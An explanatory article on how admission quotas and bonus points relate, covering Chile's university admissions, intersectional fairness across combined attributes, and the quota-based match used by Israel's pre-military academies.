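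In the other direction, from quotas to bonus points, the bonus is the gap between the two groups' cutoffs, as in the four-seat example. Mathioudakis and colleagues' proof uses a continuous distribution of scores and shares of applicants, so they don't have to round to whole people.

This argument no longer works with several attributes. The quotas fix how many low-income people and how many women get in, but not how many low-income women, so the quotas alone do not determine a cutoff for each combination of attributes. The school needs a further criterion to choose among the entering classes that satisfy the quotas.

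### The argument for several attributes

The natural choice is the class with the highest total score. Let applicant i have score s_i, and let a_ij be 1 if the applicant has attribute j and 0 otherwise. The school has k seats and a minimum q_j for each attribute, and an admitted person counts toward every minimum that applies. Write x_i = 1 for an applicant who gets in and 0 for one who does not, and for the moment allow fractions in between. The school then wants to

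- maximise Σ s_i x_i,
- with Σ x_i = k,
- and Σ a_ij x_i ≥ q_j for every attribute j.

Now put a price p_j, zero or more, on each minimum, and a price c on a seat. For every class that satisfies the limits,

Σ s_i x_i ≤ Σ (s_i + Σ_j p_j a_ij − c) x_i + ck − Σ_j p_j q_j.

This holds because the right side equals the total score plus each price times the number of people admitted above the corresponding minimum, and none of these added terms can be negative. The right side is largest when the school admits everyone whose bracket is positive, meaning their score plus prices exceeds c, and rejects everyone whose bracket is negative.

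By the duality theorem of linear programming, some set of prices makes the largest possible value of the right side equal to the best total score. At those prices, the two sides must be equal for the best class. That class therefore includes the applicants whose score plus prices is above the cutoff c and excludes those below it. Any minimum that the class exceeds must have a price of zero. The prices are therefore bonus points, and a quota that the school would meet anyway needs no bonus.

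The ten applicants and four seats from the first section can serve as an example. The school wants at least two low-income pupils and at least one with a disability. Two of the classes that satisfy this are 95, 92, 88 and 75, with a total of 350, and 95, 88, 86 and 82, with a total of 351. The second total is the highest possible. Bonuses of 10.5 for low income and 6.5 for disability produce that class:

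| Score | Attributes | Bonus | Adjusted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Low income | 10.5 | 98.5 | Admitted |
| 95 | None | 0 | 95 | Admitted |
| 86 | Disability | 6.5 | 92.5 | Admitted |
| 82 | Low income | 10.5 | 92.5 | Admitted |
| 92 | None | 0 | 92 | Rejected |
| 75 | Both | 17 | 92 | Rejected |
| 90 | None | 0 | 90 | Rejected |
| 80 | Disability | 6.5 | 86.5 | Rejected |
| 84 | None | 0 | 84 | Rejected |
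| 70 | Low income | 10.5 | 80.5 | Rejected |

One can check the result without the theorem. The four admitted pupils have 27.5 bonus points in total. Any other class that meets both minimums has at least as many bonus points, and its adjusted total cannot be higher, because the admitted pupils have the four highest adjusted scores. So its total of original scores cannot be higher either. By the same reasoning, quotas can select any class that bonuses select if the school sets each group's minimum to the number of pupils from that group in the class.

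Each bonus also measures how much the school's best total changes when the corresponding quota changes by one student. If the school lowered the low-income minimum from two to one, its best total would rise by 10, to 361. If it raised the minimum to three, the total would fall by 11, to 340. The low-income bonus therefore has to lie between 10 and 11. For disability, the corresponding changes are 6 and 7.

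### Where the match breaks down

The quotas must select the class with the highest total. Another procedure could admit the pupils with 95, 92, 88 and 75. That class also satisfies both minimums, but no pair of bonuses selects it. The pupil with 75 would need 15 to 17 bonus points to get in, and any two bonuses with that sum would also lift the pupil with 82 or the one with 86 above the cutoff.

Fractions of people can also cause trouble, though not with two yes-or-no attributes. In that case the relaxed problem always has a best solution in whole people, because every square block of its coefficients has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. With three attributes it can fail. Suppose a school has two seats and must admit at least one low-income applicant, one from a public school and one woman, with these five to choose from:

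| Score | Low income | Public school | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | No | No |
| 82 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 81 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best class consists of the applicants with scores of 100 and 65. To select them with bonus points, the school would have to keep the applicants with 82, 81 and 80 below 100, so the three possible pairs of bonuses must add up to less than 18, 19 and 20, respectively. All three bonuses together then come to less than 28.5, so the applicant with 65 ends up below 93.5. The solution to the relaxed problem admits half of each of the four applicants other than the one with 65.

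The mismatch is small. A bonus of 20 for low income alone admits the applicants with 82 and 81, who satisfy all three minimums and whose total is only 2 points below the best. In general, the relaxed problem has a best solution in which the number of split applicants is at most one more than the number of attributes. Chile uses three attributes, so at most four applicants are split, and bonuses can come within a few seats of any quotas the school can fill. Mathioudakis and colleagues assume a continuous distribution, in which a few people have no weight, so the match is exact.

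How bonuses combine depends on how the quotas count people. Adding bonuses together, as Gale and Marian do, corresponds to counting an admitted person toward every quota that applies. If each person could fill only one quota, the same argument would still give bonuses, but someone with several attributes would get only the largest one instead of the sum.

This match holds for one quota per attribute, but not generally for one quota per combination of attributes. With m yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^m combinations, counting the people who have none. Quotas for every combination can produce a different cutoff for each, which additive points cannot always reproduce with only m bonuses and one common cutoff.

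Two attributes are enough to show the difference. Suppose the school reserves one of its four seats for a pupil with both low income and a disability, and fills the other three by score. It admits the pupils with 95, 92, 90 and 75. To admit the same pupils with bonus points, it would have to keep the low-income bonus below 2, or the low-income pupil with 88 would overtake the one with 90. It would also have to keep the disability bonus below 4, because the pupil with a disability has 86. The pupil with 75 would then reach less than 81, which is too low for admission. A special bonus of 14 for the combination would solve this, but a school that does the same for every combination needs almost as many bonuses as combinations.

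Real scores have this kind of pattern. In *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues (2020) studied an unnamed country whose admission system is much like Chile's. Among high-income students in developed regions, those from private schools scored about 35 points higher on average than those from public ones. Among low-income students the gap was only about 10 points, so no single bonus for school type would suit both groups.

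They therefore aimed for equal admission rates across all 12 combinations of three income bands, two school types and two kinds of region. They simulated 75,000 students competing for one programme. When it admitted 5% of them, equal rates lowered the average score of those admitted by about 10 points on a scale up to 850. The drop was about 2.5 points when it admitted half. The simulation leaves out the weakest applicants, because all of these students had in reality won a place somewhere.

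At real programmes, some combinations of groups had almost no applicants. The researchers had to ignore any combination with fewer than three, because admitting or rejecting one person would change the admission rate too much. Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams also construct policies for combinations in *Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities*. What a school loses by ignoring combinations is a separate question.

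### Setting bonuses a year ahead

All of this assumes that the school knows its applicants. Çelebi and Flynn show that when it does not, points are the best policy only if the school is indifferent to the risk of uneven diversity, and quotas are best only if it is extremely averse to that risk. A school that uses points must also decide how many to give.

In *Designing Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty*, Hertweck, Castillo and Mathioudakis (2022) tested ways of setting bonuses on Chile's admission records from 2004 to 2017, by which time there were about 1,500 programmes. They set bonuses for income and for gender separately. One method copied the bonus that would have been ideal the year before. Another averaged the ideal bonuses of the past three or five years. A third used a model trained on past applications to simulate 50 or 200 possible sets of applicants, then averaged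 the ideal bonuses for those sets.

Copying the previous year's ideal bonus gave the worst results across programmes as a whole. The gap in admission rates at a programme varied so much from year to year that the previous year's figure was a worse forecast than assuming no gap. In 2016, the copied bonuses left the average income gap very slightly wider than it would have been with no bonuses. Averaging over several years gave smaller, safer bonuses and worked about as well as the model.

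Most programmes had more places than applicants and needed no bonus. A fairer test is to look only at programmes where either low-income applicants or their richer competitors had been at a consistent disadvantage for three years. There were 34 such programmes in 2016 and 29 in 2017. In these programmes, bonuses based on the five-year average narrowed the income gap by 5.9 percentage points in 2016 and 8.5 in 2017. The paper's figures imply that bonuses set with perfect foresight would have narrowed it by 10.8 and 16.4 points, so those set in advance achieved a little over half of the possible reduction. The average admission score fell by less than one point.

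A programme can also limit the fall in its average score beforehand. With a single bonus of 10 points, the average cannot fall by more than 10, because nobody admitted through the bonus scores more than 10 points below the person they displace.

The individual results were more erratic, as one of the country's most selective medical programmes illustrates:

| Low-income share of those admitted | 2016 | 2017 |
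|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 22% | 25% |
| Ideal bonus, known only afterwards | 33% | 47% |
| Five-year average | 33% | 37% |
| Model with 50 simulated sets | 52% | 42% |

The five-year average gave exactly the right bonus in 2016 but one that was much too small in 2017. The model's bonus was far too large in 2016 and fairly close in 2017. A fixed quota of 33%, enough to equalise admission rates in 2016, would also have been far too small in 2017. Part of the change is an artefact of the data. Chile records income in bands, and the researchers counted people below the median as low-income, so the low-income share of all applicants jumped from 36% to 47% when the bands fell differently relative to the median. A quota tied to the group's share of each year's applicants would have adjusted to this, whereas the bonus had to be set correctly in advance.

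Hertweck and colleagues recommend using several years of records and giving bonuses only at programmes where the gap persists. Their paper grew out of Hertweck's thesis, *Designing Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty* (2020), which extends the method to several groups and sets their bonuses jointly.

One engineering programme in Chile already uses a policy that doesn't require such a forecast. It fills its places by score, puts the next applicants on a waiting list, and then admits the first women on that list. This is a set-aside with the open seats filled first. According to Hertweck and colleagues, an evaluation found that the policy increased both the number of women who applied and the number admitted. If bonus points attract applicants in the same way, a programme might need to award fewer points than its past records suggest.

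## Race and gender together: why one adjustment per attribute misses some groups

A college has 100 applicants: 25 low-income women, 25 better-off women, 25 low-income men and 25 better-off men. It admits all the better-off women and all the low-income men. Half of those admitted are women and half have low incomes, as in the applicant pool, so there is no disparity by gender or by income, but no low-income women get in. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the same pattern, with race in place of income, to illustrate what they call fairness gerrymandering.

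This can happen because the totals for women and low-income students do not determine how many students come from each of the four groups. If the college admits n low-income women to a class of 50, it needs 25 − n better-off women to make half the class female and 25 − n low-income men to make half of it low-income. The remaining n places go to better-off men. Every n from 0 to 25 gives zero disparity by gender and by income, although only 12 or 13 would be close to proportional for all four groups. Fairness for every combination of attributes does guarantee fairness for each attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes.

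A dominant group can exploit this freedom. If n is 25, better-off men hold half the places though they are only a quarter of the applicants, and the college still looks perfectly representative. Çelebi (2024), in *Diversity Preferences and Affirmative Action*, proves that this is the most they can gain when all four groups are the same size. He was thinking partly of party lists. In Belgium and the Netherlands, minority women outnumber minority men among representatives, and political scientists attribute this to party leaders' strategy. One minority woman improves a list's balance on both sex and ethnicity, so the leaders need to displace fewer of the men already there.

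### Two bonuses for three groups

Few colleges would choose such a class on purpose, but Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams (2025) show in *Intersectionality* that ordinary bonuses almost unavoidably produce milder versions of it.

In the model, a college admits a share *α* of its applicants. It adjusts each applicant's score separately for each attribute and then applies one cutoff. It might add *a* points for women and *b* points for Black applicants, so that Black women get *a* + *b*. Or it might multiply women's scores by 1.1 and Black applicants' scores by 1.2, which multiplies Black women's scores by 1.32. The theorem covers both methods and many more complicated ones.

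For the class to be proportional, every group must have the same admission rate, α. A group's marginal score is the score that a share α of its members exceed. This score is t_0 for white men, t_W for white women, t_B for Black men and t_BW for Black women. After the adjustments, all four marginal scores must equal the cutoff.

White men get no bonus, so the cutoff has to be t_0. This settles both bonuses, since a must be t_0 − t_W and b must be t_0 − t_B. Black women then receive a + b, which is the right amount only if

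t_W + t_B = t_0 + t_BW.

Separate adjustments can work only if the score gap between Black and white women at this point equals the gap between Black and white men. (If the college multiplies scores, the two ratios must be equal instead.) Real scores need not meet this condition. Where the equality holds, an arbitrarily small change in one group's scores can break it, but where it fails, it still fails after any small enough change. Mathematicians call such a failure generic, and this is the sense in which separate adjustments "almost never" work.

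Carvalho and colleagues show that the result also holds for targets other than proportional representation, and when the bonuses on offer influence whether people acquire skills. They also show that however finely a college tunes separate adjustments, its class will differ from a proportional one by at least some minimum amount.

That last result is less serious than it sounds, because the minimum error can be tiny and a college, which must admit whole numbers of people, can rarely hit its targets exactly anyway. In practice, the problem's importance depends on how much the gap on one attribute varies with the other. Sometimes it varies a great deal. In the admission data that Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues used, for example, the gap between school types depended heavily on income.

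The right adjustment for each combination of race and gender is the difference between that group's marginal score and t_0. The college gets the same class by admitting the top share α of every group.

### How Black men lose in spite of a bonus

In one of Carvalho and colleagues' examples, which uses invented numbers, 10% of applicants are Black, the rest are white, and half of each race are women. The college admits half of all applicants. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 for white men, 0.25 for Black men and 0 for both groups of women. Bonuses of 0.925 for women and 0.375 for Black applicants eliminate both the race and gender disparities. The table gives the resulting admission rates and those under two other policies.

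| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71% | 32% | 42% | 32% |
| 0.925 for women, 0.375 for Black applicants | 52% | 49% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.5 for women, 0.5 for Black applicants | 59% | 40% | 49% | 59% |
| A separate bonus for each combination | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Black men start out underrepresented and end up worse off, even though they receive a bonus. The large bonus for women raises the cutoff by about 0.5, more than the 0.375 that Black men get. The college has no reason to raise their bonus, because Black women, who get both bonuses, have already brought the total for Black applicants up to its target. Anyone who looks only at the totals for race and sex will conclude that the policy has worked.

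Two bonuses need not have this effect, however. The third row of the table is calculated from the same example, but with a smaller bonus for women and a larger one for Black applicants. The rates for all four groups move closer to 50%, although a remark by Carvalho and colleagues seems to imply that no pair of bonuses can achieve this here. Women, however, make up only 42% of the class. Black men therefore lose because the college insists on exact proportionality for both attributes. A college that considered all four groups' rates could avoid this while still using just one bonus for women and one for Black applicants.

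Sometimes no pair of bonuses, one for women and one for minorities, can correct the representation of every group. In the Dutch parliament of 2013, white men and minority women were overrepresented, while white women and minority men were underrepresented. White men would get no bonus, so the cutoff would have to rise to reduce their share. The bonus for women would then have to exceed that rise to help white women, and the bonus for minorities would have to exceed it to help minority men. Minority women would receive both bonuses and become still more overrepresented.

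The bonuses in the last row are 1 for white women, 0.75 for Black men and 1 for Black women, which bring every group's average to 1. The same bonuses can be written as 1 for being a woman, 0.75 for being Black and an extra −0.75 for being both. Black women might well see the last term as a penalty, even though their total is as large as anyone's, so a college would do better to publish the total for each combination. The extra term would be positive if Black women's disadvantage were greater than those of white women and Black men added together.

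### Minimum guarantees and lost quality

Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, reach a similar result for quotas, but they judge policies by the quality of the people selected. They assume that true quality has the same distribution in every group, and that evaluators underrate candidates by multiplying their quality by a factor below 1 for each disadvantaged group they belong to. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, someone in both groups appears to have 72% of their true quality. The evaluator then picks the class that looks best, subject to any minimum guarantees a policymaker has imposed.

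With only one disadvantaged group, a suitable minimum recovers almost all the quality that would be lost to bias. With two overlapping groups, no pair of separate minimums can do so, however many candidates there are. The evaluator can always replace two people, one from each group only, with one person who belongs to both groups and one who belongs to neither. These swaps leave each group's total unchanged, as changing n does in the opening example, and the evaluator makes whichever ones appear to improve the selection.

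How much this costs depends on the bias. Mehrotra and colleagues' general formula guarantees only a very small loss. When the evaluator selects half the candidates and the four combinations are equally large, it puts the share of quality recovered at no more than

1 − ((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/24)²,

where β₁ and β₂ are the two factors. Even for the most extreme bias, that is a loss of less than 0.2%. Their better-known figure of 8/9 comes from a separate calculation for the same case, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1. As both factors approach zero, so that evaluators see almost no merit in anyone from either group, separate minimums can recover at most 8/9 of the quality of the best possible class.

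The table shows the same case with less extreme biases, which is more useful. It assumes equal factors for the two groups and a very large number of candidates.

| Factor for each group | Quality with no minimums | Quality with a proportional minimum for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| Close to 0 | 83.3% | 66.7% |

Even when evaluators are so biased that they halve their estimate of people's quality for each group they belong to, separate minimums recover nearly everything. But they admit 56% of the people in both groups or neither, and only 44% of those in exactly one. In the bottom row, the minimums do more harm than good. The evaluator wants everyone who belongs to neither group, and gives up the least in meeting both minimums by admitting everyone who belongs to both, including the weakest. This is the opening example with n at 25. To reach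 8/9, the policymaker would have to choose different minimums, such as a third of the places each instead of half.

The case against separate minimums therefore rests more on representation than on lost quality, unless bias is severe or the groups' disadvantages together do more damage than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study of Swedish research fellowships in which women without ties to the committee received lower scores than both women with ties and men without them. This shows that both attributes mattered, but two separate penalties added together would produce the same pattern.

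In their model, setting a minimum for each combination of attributes solves the problem. They set each minimum slightly below the group's proportional share if the group is large and slightly above it if the group is small. As the number of candidates grows, the share of quality recovered approaches 100%, whatever the size of the bias. The bias never changes the order of candidates within a combination, so evaluators pick the right people once the number from each combination is right, and the policymaker does not need to know how biased the evaluators are.

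This depends heavily on the assumption that true quality has the same distribution in every group. If poor schooling has left one group less prepared, proportional minimums will admit some weaker candidates, and a policymaker would have to defend the minimums on other grounds. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that independent draws of quality may be unrealistic, and their model leaves out any effect of the minimums on future bias or behaviour.

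Separate minimums recover almost all the quality in one special case, when the evaluators' apparent scores for equally good candidates at the cutoff satisfy t_W + t_B = t_0 + t_BW. Additive bonuses need the same equation to hold, which fits the near-equivalence between bonuses and separate quotas in Chile. Suppose the cutoff is at a true quality of 0.5 and the factors are 0.9 and 0.8. The apparent scores are then 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.36, so the two sides of the equation are nearly equal, at 0.85 and 0.86.

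An employer here could remove the bias completely, including for people in both groups, by dividing the apparent scores by 0.9 for one group and 0.8 for the other. Carvalho and colleagues point out that Mehrotra and colleagues' model is one of the rare cases in which separate adjustments can give a proportional result. But the employer would have to know the factors and be sure that the bias is multiplicative.

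### Objections to counting combinations

With more than a few attributes, many combinations have hardly any members. If a college admits 5% of its applicants and 12 applicants share a combination, their proportional share is 0.6 of a place. The computation remains manageable because each applicant belongs to exactly one combination and the college can ignore empty ones.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem small groups are. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, consider it impossible to measure fairness for every combination directly from data. Kearns and colleagues see no large statistical obstacle, because the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. They can reach this conclusion because their measure multiplies a group's gap by the group's size, so even a gross injustice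 to a very small group counts for little.

Someone also has to decide which combinations of attributes count. Kearns and colleagues observe that no selector can be fair to every conceivable group, because the rejected applicants are themselves a group with an admission rate of zero. Carvalho and colleagues worry that people may never reach political agreement on a reasonable number of identities, because they will keep asking for new ones to be recognized.

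Colleges have a weaker excuse than other selectors for lacking data on combinations of attributes. CEPR's *Intersectional affirmative action* says that these figures are often unavailable. Çelebi found that Apple, Microsoft and MIT published separate totals for race and sex, while Google and Stanford published figures for the two combined. A college that gives bonuses for two attributes must already know which applicants have both. If it wants its admissions to match the makeup of its applicant pool, it can count the combinations from its own files.

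Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a harder time, because they want panels that resemble the whole population. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) say in *Maximally Random Sortition* that organisers generally cannot set quotas for combinations, since there are too many and their population shares are often unknown. Random selection offers assemblies another protection. De Azevedo and Gölz's method picks at random from all the panels that satisfy the separate quotas, and it tends to produce a better mix of combinations than the methods in wide use. The opening example shows why. Exactly one of the classes of 50 with zero disparities has no low-income women and no better-off men, while more than 98% have between 10 and 15 low-income women. A college that selects by score lacks this protection, because the scores determine which of these classes it admits.

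A selector may care only about the totals for each attribute, as a college with a legal duty to report on race and sex separately might well do. That position is coherent, but it can cause an applicant to lose a place because a competitor withdrew. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Distributional Preferences for Market Design*, describe a school with two seats that wants one low-income pupil and one minority pupil, and counts a pupil with both attributes towards both goals. Its four applicants, in descending order of priority, have both attributes, neither, low income only and minority status only. The school admits the top two. If the top pupil withdraws, the school needs the bottom two to meet its goals, so the pupil with neither attribute loses a place.

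In a match like New York's, this can easily go wrong. The top pupil may apply to the school only in a later round, after another school rejects them, and by then the school has turned away the pupil with neither attribute, whom it would now like to admit. Çelebi proves that any selector that judges diversity by totals alone and wants at least one member from every group will face some situation of this kind. Bonus points avoid the problem, because a withdrawal can only lower the cutoff, but they do not guarantee any group a place.

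### Extra points for a combination

A college that wants to keep bonus points can add a term for each combination, as in the race-and-gender example, in effect treating "Black woman" as a further attribute with its own bonus. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) does the same with quotas by giving Black women an additional label that can have its own limit. By the linear programming argument from the Chilean case, each extra quota corresponds to an extra bonus. A minimum can only add points, however, so the −0.75 in the example would correspond to a cap on Black women. Separate minimums for white women, Black men and Black women avoid the cap and lead to bonuses of 1, 0.75 and 1.

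If the college sets a separate bonus for every combination of attributes, points can reproduce any set of cutoffs that quotas for those combinations produce. The college needs just as many numbers and the same data as it would for quotas. Small groups are just as hard to handle with points, and perhaps harder, because a bonus that the college sets in advance from the scores of five or six past applicants may be badly wrong, whereas a quota can still guarantee the group one place. Brazil reserves seats for each combination, which it can do because it uses only a few attributes.

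A college could also add terms for combinations of attributes only where they seem necessary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends this for BARP, a method that estimates evaluators' biases. The user first runs BARP without these terms, compares each combination's scores with everyone else's, and adds a term where the difference is significant or experts have reason to suspect discrimination. However, Carvalho and colleagues prove that if even one combination receives only the sum of its separate bonuses, exact proportionality is lost except in special cases. Most colleges could accept that error for a group of a dozen applicants, but for a group as large as the low-income women in the opening example, they should at least count how many got in.

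## Israel's pre-military academies: why several overlapping quotas are hard to fill

Most of the selections so far have involved two or three attributes. Israel's pre-military academies set quotas for many more at once, including sex, region, school, religiousness and membership of minority groups. With so many overlapping quotas, no known method can quickly find a class that meets them all in every case, or even always determine quickly whether one exists. Still, software can handle most real cases, and the academies have managed with a simple shortcut. The remaining difficulties come mainly from small classes, contradictory quotas and the need to explain the result.

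### How the academies choose

The academies offer a year of study and volunteering between high school and military service. A growing share of Israeli teenagers attend them, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Israeli pre-army academies see growing interest from Diaspora Jewish teens*. Most have 25 to 100 places, and many aim to bring together people from all parts of Israeli society. They used to build their classes one candidate at a time, correcting any imbalance as they went. To do this they had to know who was coming, so they made offers that expired within days, often before candidates had visited any other academy.

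Gonczarowski, Kovalio and colleagues (2019), in *Matching for the Israeli "Mechinot" Gap-Year Programs*, describe the central match they designed as a replacement. It first ran in January 2018, covering 35 programmes with 1,760 places but not the religious academies. Each programme ranks its candidates, lists the categories that matter to it and marks who belongs to each. For any category it can set a firm cap and a minimum guarantee that the match may fail to meet. Candidates rank the programmes, and the match assigns places by deferred acceptance, the procedure New York's high schools use. Whenever candidates apply to a programme, the match uses a fixed rule to choose among them.

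According to *Achieving Balanced Representation in School Choice with Diversity Goals* (2024), the academies count a candidate towards every category that applies. For example, a religious woman from the north can count towards three categories.

### Nested and overlapping caps

If a programme sets only caps, the rule is greedy, meaning that it goes down the ranking and takes each candidate unless that would break a cap. The same method suits the United States diversity visa lottery, which ranks applicants by random number. The lottery caps each country at 7% and also caps each region of the world, at a level that Arnosti says varies with recent immigration. Every country lies within one region, so the categories are nested, meaning that any two either don't overlap or one contains the other.

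(The lottery is not running at present. The State Department's *Diversity Visa Issuance Updated Guidance* (2026) announced a pause on all diversity visas in August. Rahman (2026), in *Green card update*, reports that on October 29 an appeals court suspended an order to open registration for the 2027 lottery.)

Suppose there are four visas, and at most one can go to each country and two to each region. In lottery order, the first two applicants come from country A, the third from B and the fourth from C, all in the northern region. The fifth and sixth come from D and the seventh from E, both in the south. The greedy method takes the first applicant, skips the second because A has reached its cap, takes the third, and skips the fourth because the north has reached its cap. It then takes the fifth, skips the sixth because D has reached its cap, and takes the seventh. This fills all four visas,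 as would any other order of these seven people.

With nested caps, the greedy method fills as many places as any valid selection can. Its highest-ranked member also ranks at least as high as the highest-ranked member of any other valid selection, and the same is true of the second-highest and so on down. To see why, suppose we start with a different valid selection and add the first person whom the greedy method took but this selection left out. That may break several caps at once, perhaps those for a country, its region and the total number of visas. But each of these categories contains the next smaller one, so removing one lower-ranked person from the smallest repairs every cap.

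This argument fails when categories overlap. Suppose an academy has two places and accepts at most one woman and at most one person from the north. Its only candidates, in order of rank, are a woman from the north, a man from the north and a woman from the south. The greedy method takes the northern woman, who uses up both caps, so the second place stays empty. Admitting the other two candidates would have filled both places. To add the northern woman to that class, the academy would have to remove both of them.

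The academy gets either its first choice alone or its second and third choices, and neither outcome is clearly better. When quotas overlap, people can often disagree in this way. In the 2021 election of Chile's constitutional assembly, each party list in a district won a set number of seats, and each district also had to elect equal numbers of men and women. In one district, votes alone would have elected three women and one man. Under Chile's rule, the woman with the fewest votes lost her seat to a man from her list, but when Arnosti asked students which woman should lose her seat, they were divided between two of the three.

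Overlapping caps can also leave a place empty because of the order in which candidates apply. Suppose the academy instead ranks the southern woman first, the northern woman second and the northern man third. If the two northerners apply first, the academy keeps the woman and rejects the man. When the southern woman applies later, she displaces the northern woman. The man would now fit within the caps, but the academy has already rejected him. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore added a final stage that gives such candidates the empty places. In 2018 it placed four people who would otherwise have gone unplaced.

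### Adding minimums

An academy that sets only maximum quotas can always meet them, since even an empty class does. Once it adds minimums, there may be no valid class, and deciding whether one exists is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed class quickly by counting its members in each category, but, as with fair test weights, nobody knows a method that always finds a valid one quickly. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades, so most computer scientists doubt that it exists. Checking every possible class is impractical, because an academy choosing 25 people from 100 candidates has about 2.4 × 10²³ classes to consider.

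Deciding whether overlapping caps leave room for a full class is just as hard, even without minimums for particular groups, because having to fill every place is itself a minimum.

Nested categories remain easy to handle even when they have minimums. The selector fills the smallest categories first, since their members also count towards the larger ones. If an academy wants three people from the north, including two from one town, it can choose the two from the town first and then needs only one more from the north.

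The academies' categories overlap, so the match uses a shortcut with two passes:

1. Go down the ranking and take each candidate who belongs to at least one category still short of its minimum, unless this breaks a cap.
2. Go down the ranking again and take anyone else who does not break a cap, until the class is full.

The shortcut can miss a valid class. Suppose an academy has two places and wants at least one person from the north, one religious person, one woman and one low-income person. Two people could meet all four minimums, because one person can count toward several.

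| Rank | Categories that apply |
|---|---|
| 1 | From the north, religious |
| 2 | From the north, woman |
| 3 | Religious, low income |

The first pass takes the top candidate, then the second because the class still needs a woman. This fills the class without a low-income member, although the second and third candidates together would have met all four minimums.

Gonczarowski and colleagues also considered a rule that always takes the candidate who helps with the most unmet minimums. It fails here too, because all three candidates help with two minimums at the start. The rule therefore takes the top-ranked one, and neither of the others can then meet all the remaining minimums. The designers preferred the two-pass rule because this one would systematically let a few people with many attributes fill most of the minimums, so fewer people would benefit.

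Many programmes that wanted, say, 25 men and 25 women entered 25 as both the minimum and the cap for each sex, which nearly disabled the other minimums. Every candidate would have helped with an unmet minimum until the places for their sex ran out, so the first pass would have filled the whole class in order of rank, regardless of the other minimums. The designers told these programmes to drop the minimums for sex, since the two caps were enough. From 2019 they also moved candidates who help only with a minimum for sex to a separate, later pass.

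Other shortcuts deal with one category at a time. According to Arnosti, New York City's affordable housing lotteries work this way: the city first considers applicants with disabilities, then residents of the local district, then city employees, then everyone else. In his small example, this procedure gives apartments to the applicants with lottery numbers 3, 4, 5 and 8. Giving them to numbers 1, 3, 5 and 8 would have satisfied the same rules, so the applicant with number 1 loses an apartment only because of the procedure.

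### Where the difficulty begins

In *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) worked out how many attributes it takes to make it hard to find the committee with the highest total score that satisfies every quota. An attribute is a set of labels, such as regions, where a person can have two labels only if one lies inside the other. Country and continent therefore count as a single attribute. The number of attributes needed depends on whether each quota is a range, such as 10 to 15 women, or an arbitrary set of permitted numbers, such as any even number of women.

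| Independent attributes | Quotas are ranges | Quotas are arbitrary sets of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Two | Fast | NP-hard |
| Three | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Fast" here means that computing time grows only moderately with the number of candidates and labels. The results are the same if the selector only wants to know whether a valid committee exists.

Quota ranges for two attributes are manageable because the candidates fit in a grid, with a row for each region and a column for each sex, and the quotas limit only the row and column totals. As with two yes-or-no attributes in the Chilean case, allowing fractions of people does not improve the best total, so methods for the easier fractional problem also solve the problem of selecting whole people.

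This advantage disappears if a quota can allow any arbitrary set of numbers. The proof that the problem is hard with two attributes uses categories from which the committee must take either nobody or exactly three people. Real quotas are seldom like this, although an academy with four beds to a room might want the number of women to be a multiple of four.

The proof for three attributes with ranges uses quotas that are almost as strange. They are like requiring a class of 30 to include exactly one person from each of 30 towns, one from each of 30 schools and one speaker of each of 30 languages. Choosing the class would be easy with only the town and school quotas, but no known method is fast in every case once the language quotas are added.

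When the quotas are ranges and there are only a few labels, the problem becomes manageable again, however many attributes the labels describe. The selector decides how many people to take from each combination of labels, then takes the highest scorers in each. New York sets priorities for pupils from low-income families, pupils learning English and pupils with disabilities. These three groups give eight combinations, so a school would have to choose only eight numbers even if thousands of pupils applied. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, which limits this method. Having few labels also helps much less if the permitted numbers are arbitrary rather than ranges.

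Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Committee Elections with Candidate Attribute Constraints*, find a similar result for logical rules, such as "a committee with an economist must also have a lawyer". These rules can be hard to satisfy when each candidate has several attributes, but not when there are few attributes in total.

The academies are closer than New York's schools to the cases where quotas are hard to fill, because they use more than three attributes, and school and home town each have many possible values. But a typical limit on school or home town, such as at most five people from any one town, is far looser than the quotas in the proofs.

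### Filling quotas in practice

Quotas on many attributes can still be practical. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and integer programming software often solves large problems of this type quickly. It solves the problem from the Chilean case without allowing fractions of people, and it can rule out huge numbers of possible classes at once instead of examining each one. Arnosti considers it adequate for most practical selection problems.

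He uses it to improve on the greedy method. The selector uses the software to check whether any valid class contains the next candidate together with everyone taken so far, and if so, admits the candidate. This "top-down" method always finds a valid class when one exists, and no other valid class is at least as good at every position in the ranking. In the example with four minimums, it rejects the top candidate, whom no valid class includes, and takes the other two. In the earlier example with two caps, it would still leave a place empty unless the academy also required a full class.

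Arnosti points out that a single run can give the same result if each applicant's weight is twice that of the applicant ranked just below. But with more than about 50 applicants, the weights become too large for ordinary software to handle exactly, so a school would probably have to run the check once for each applicant.

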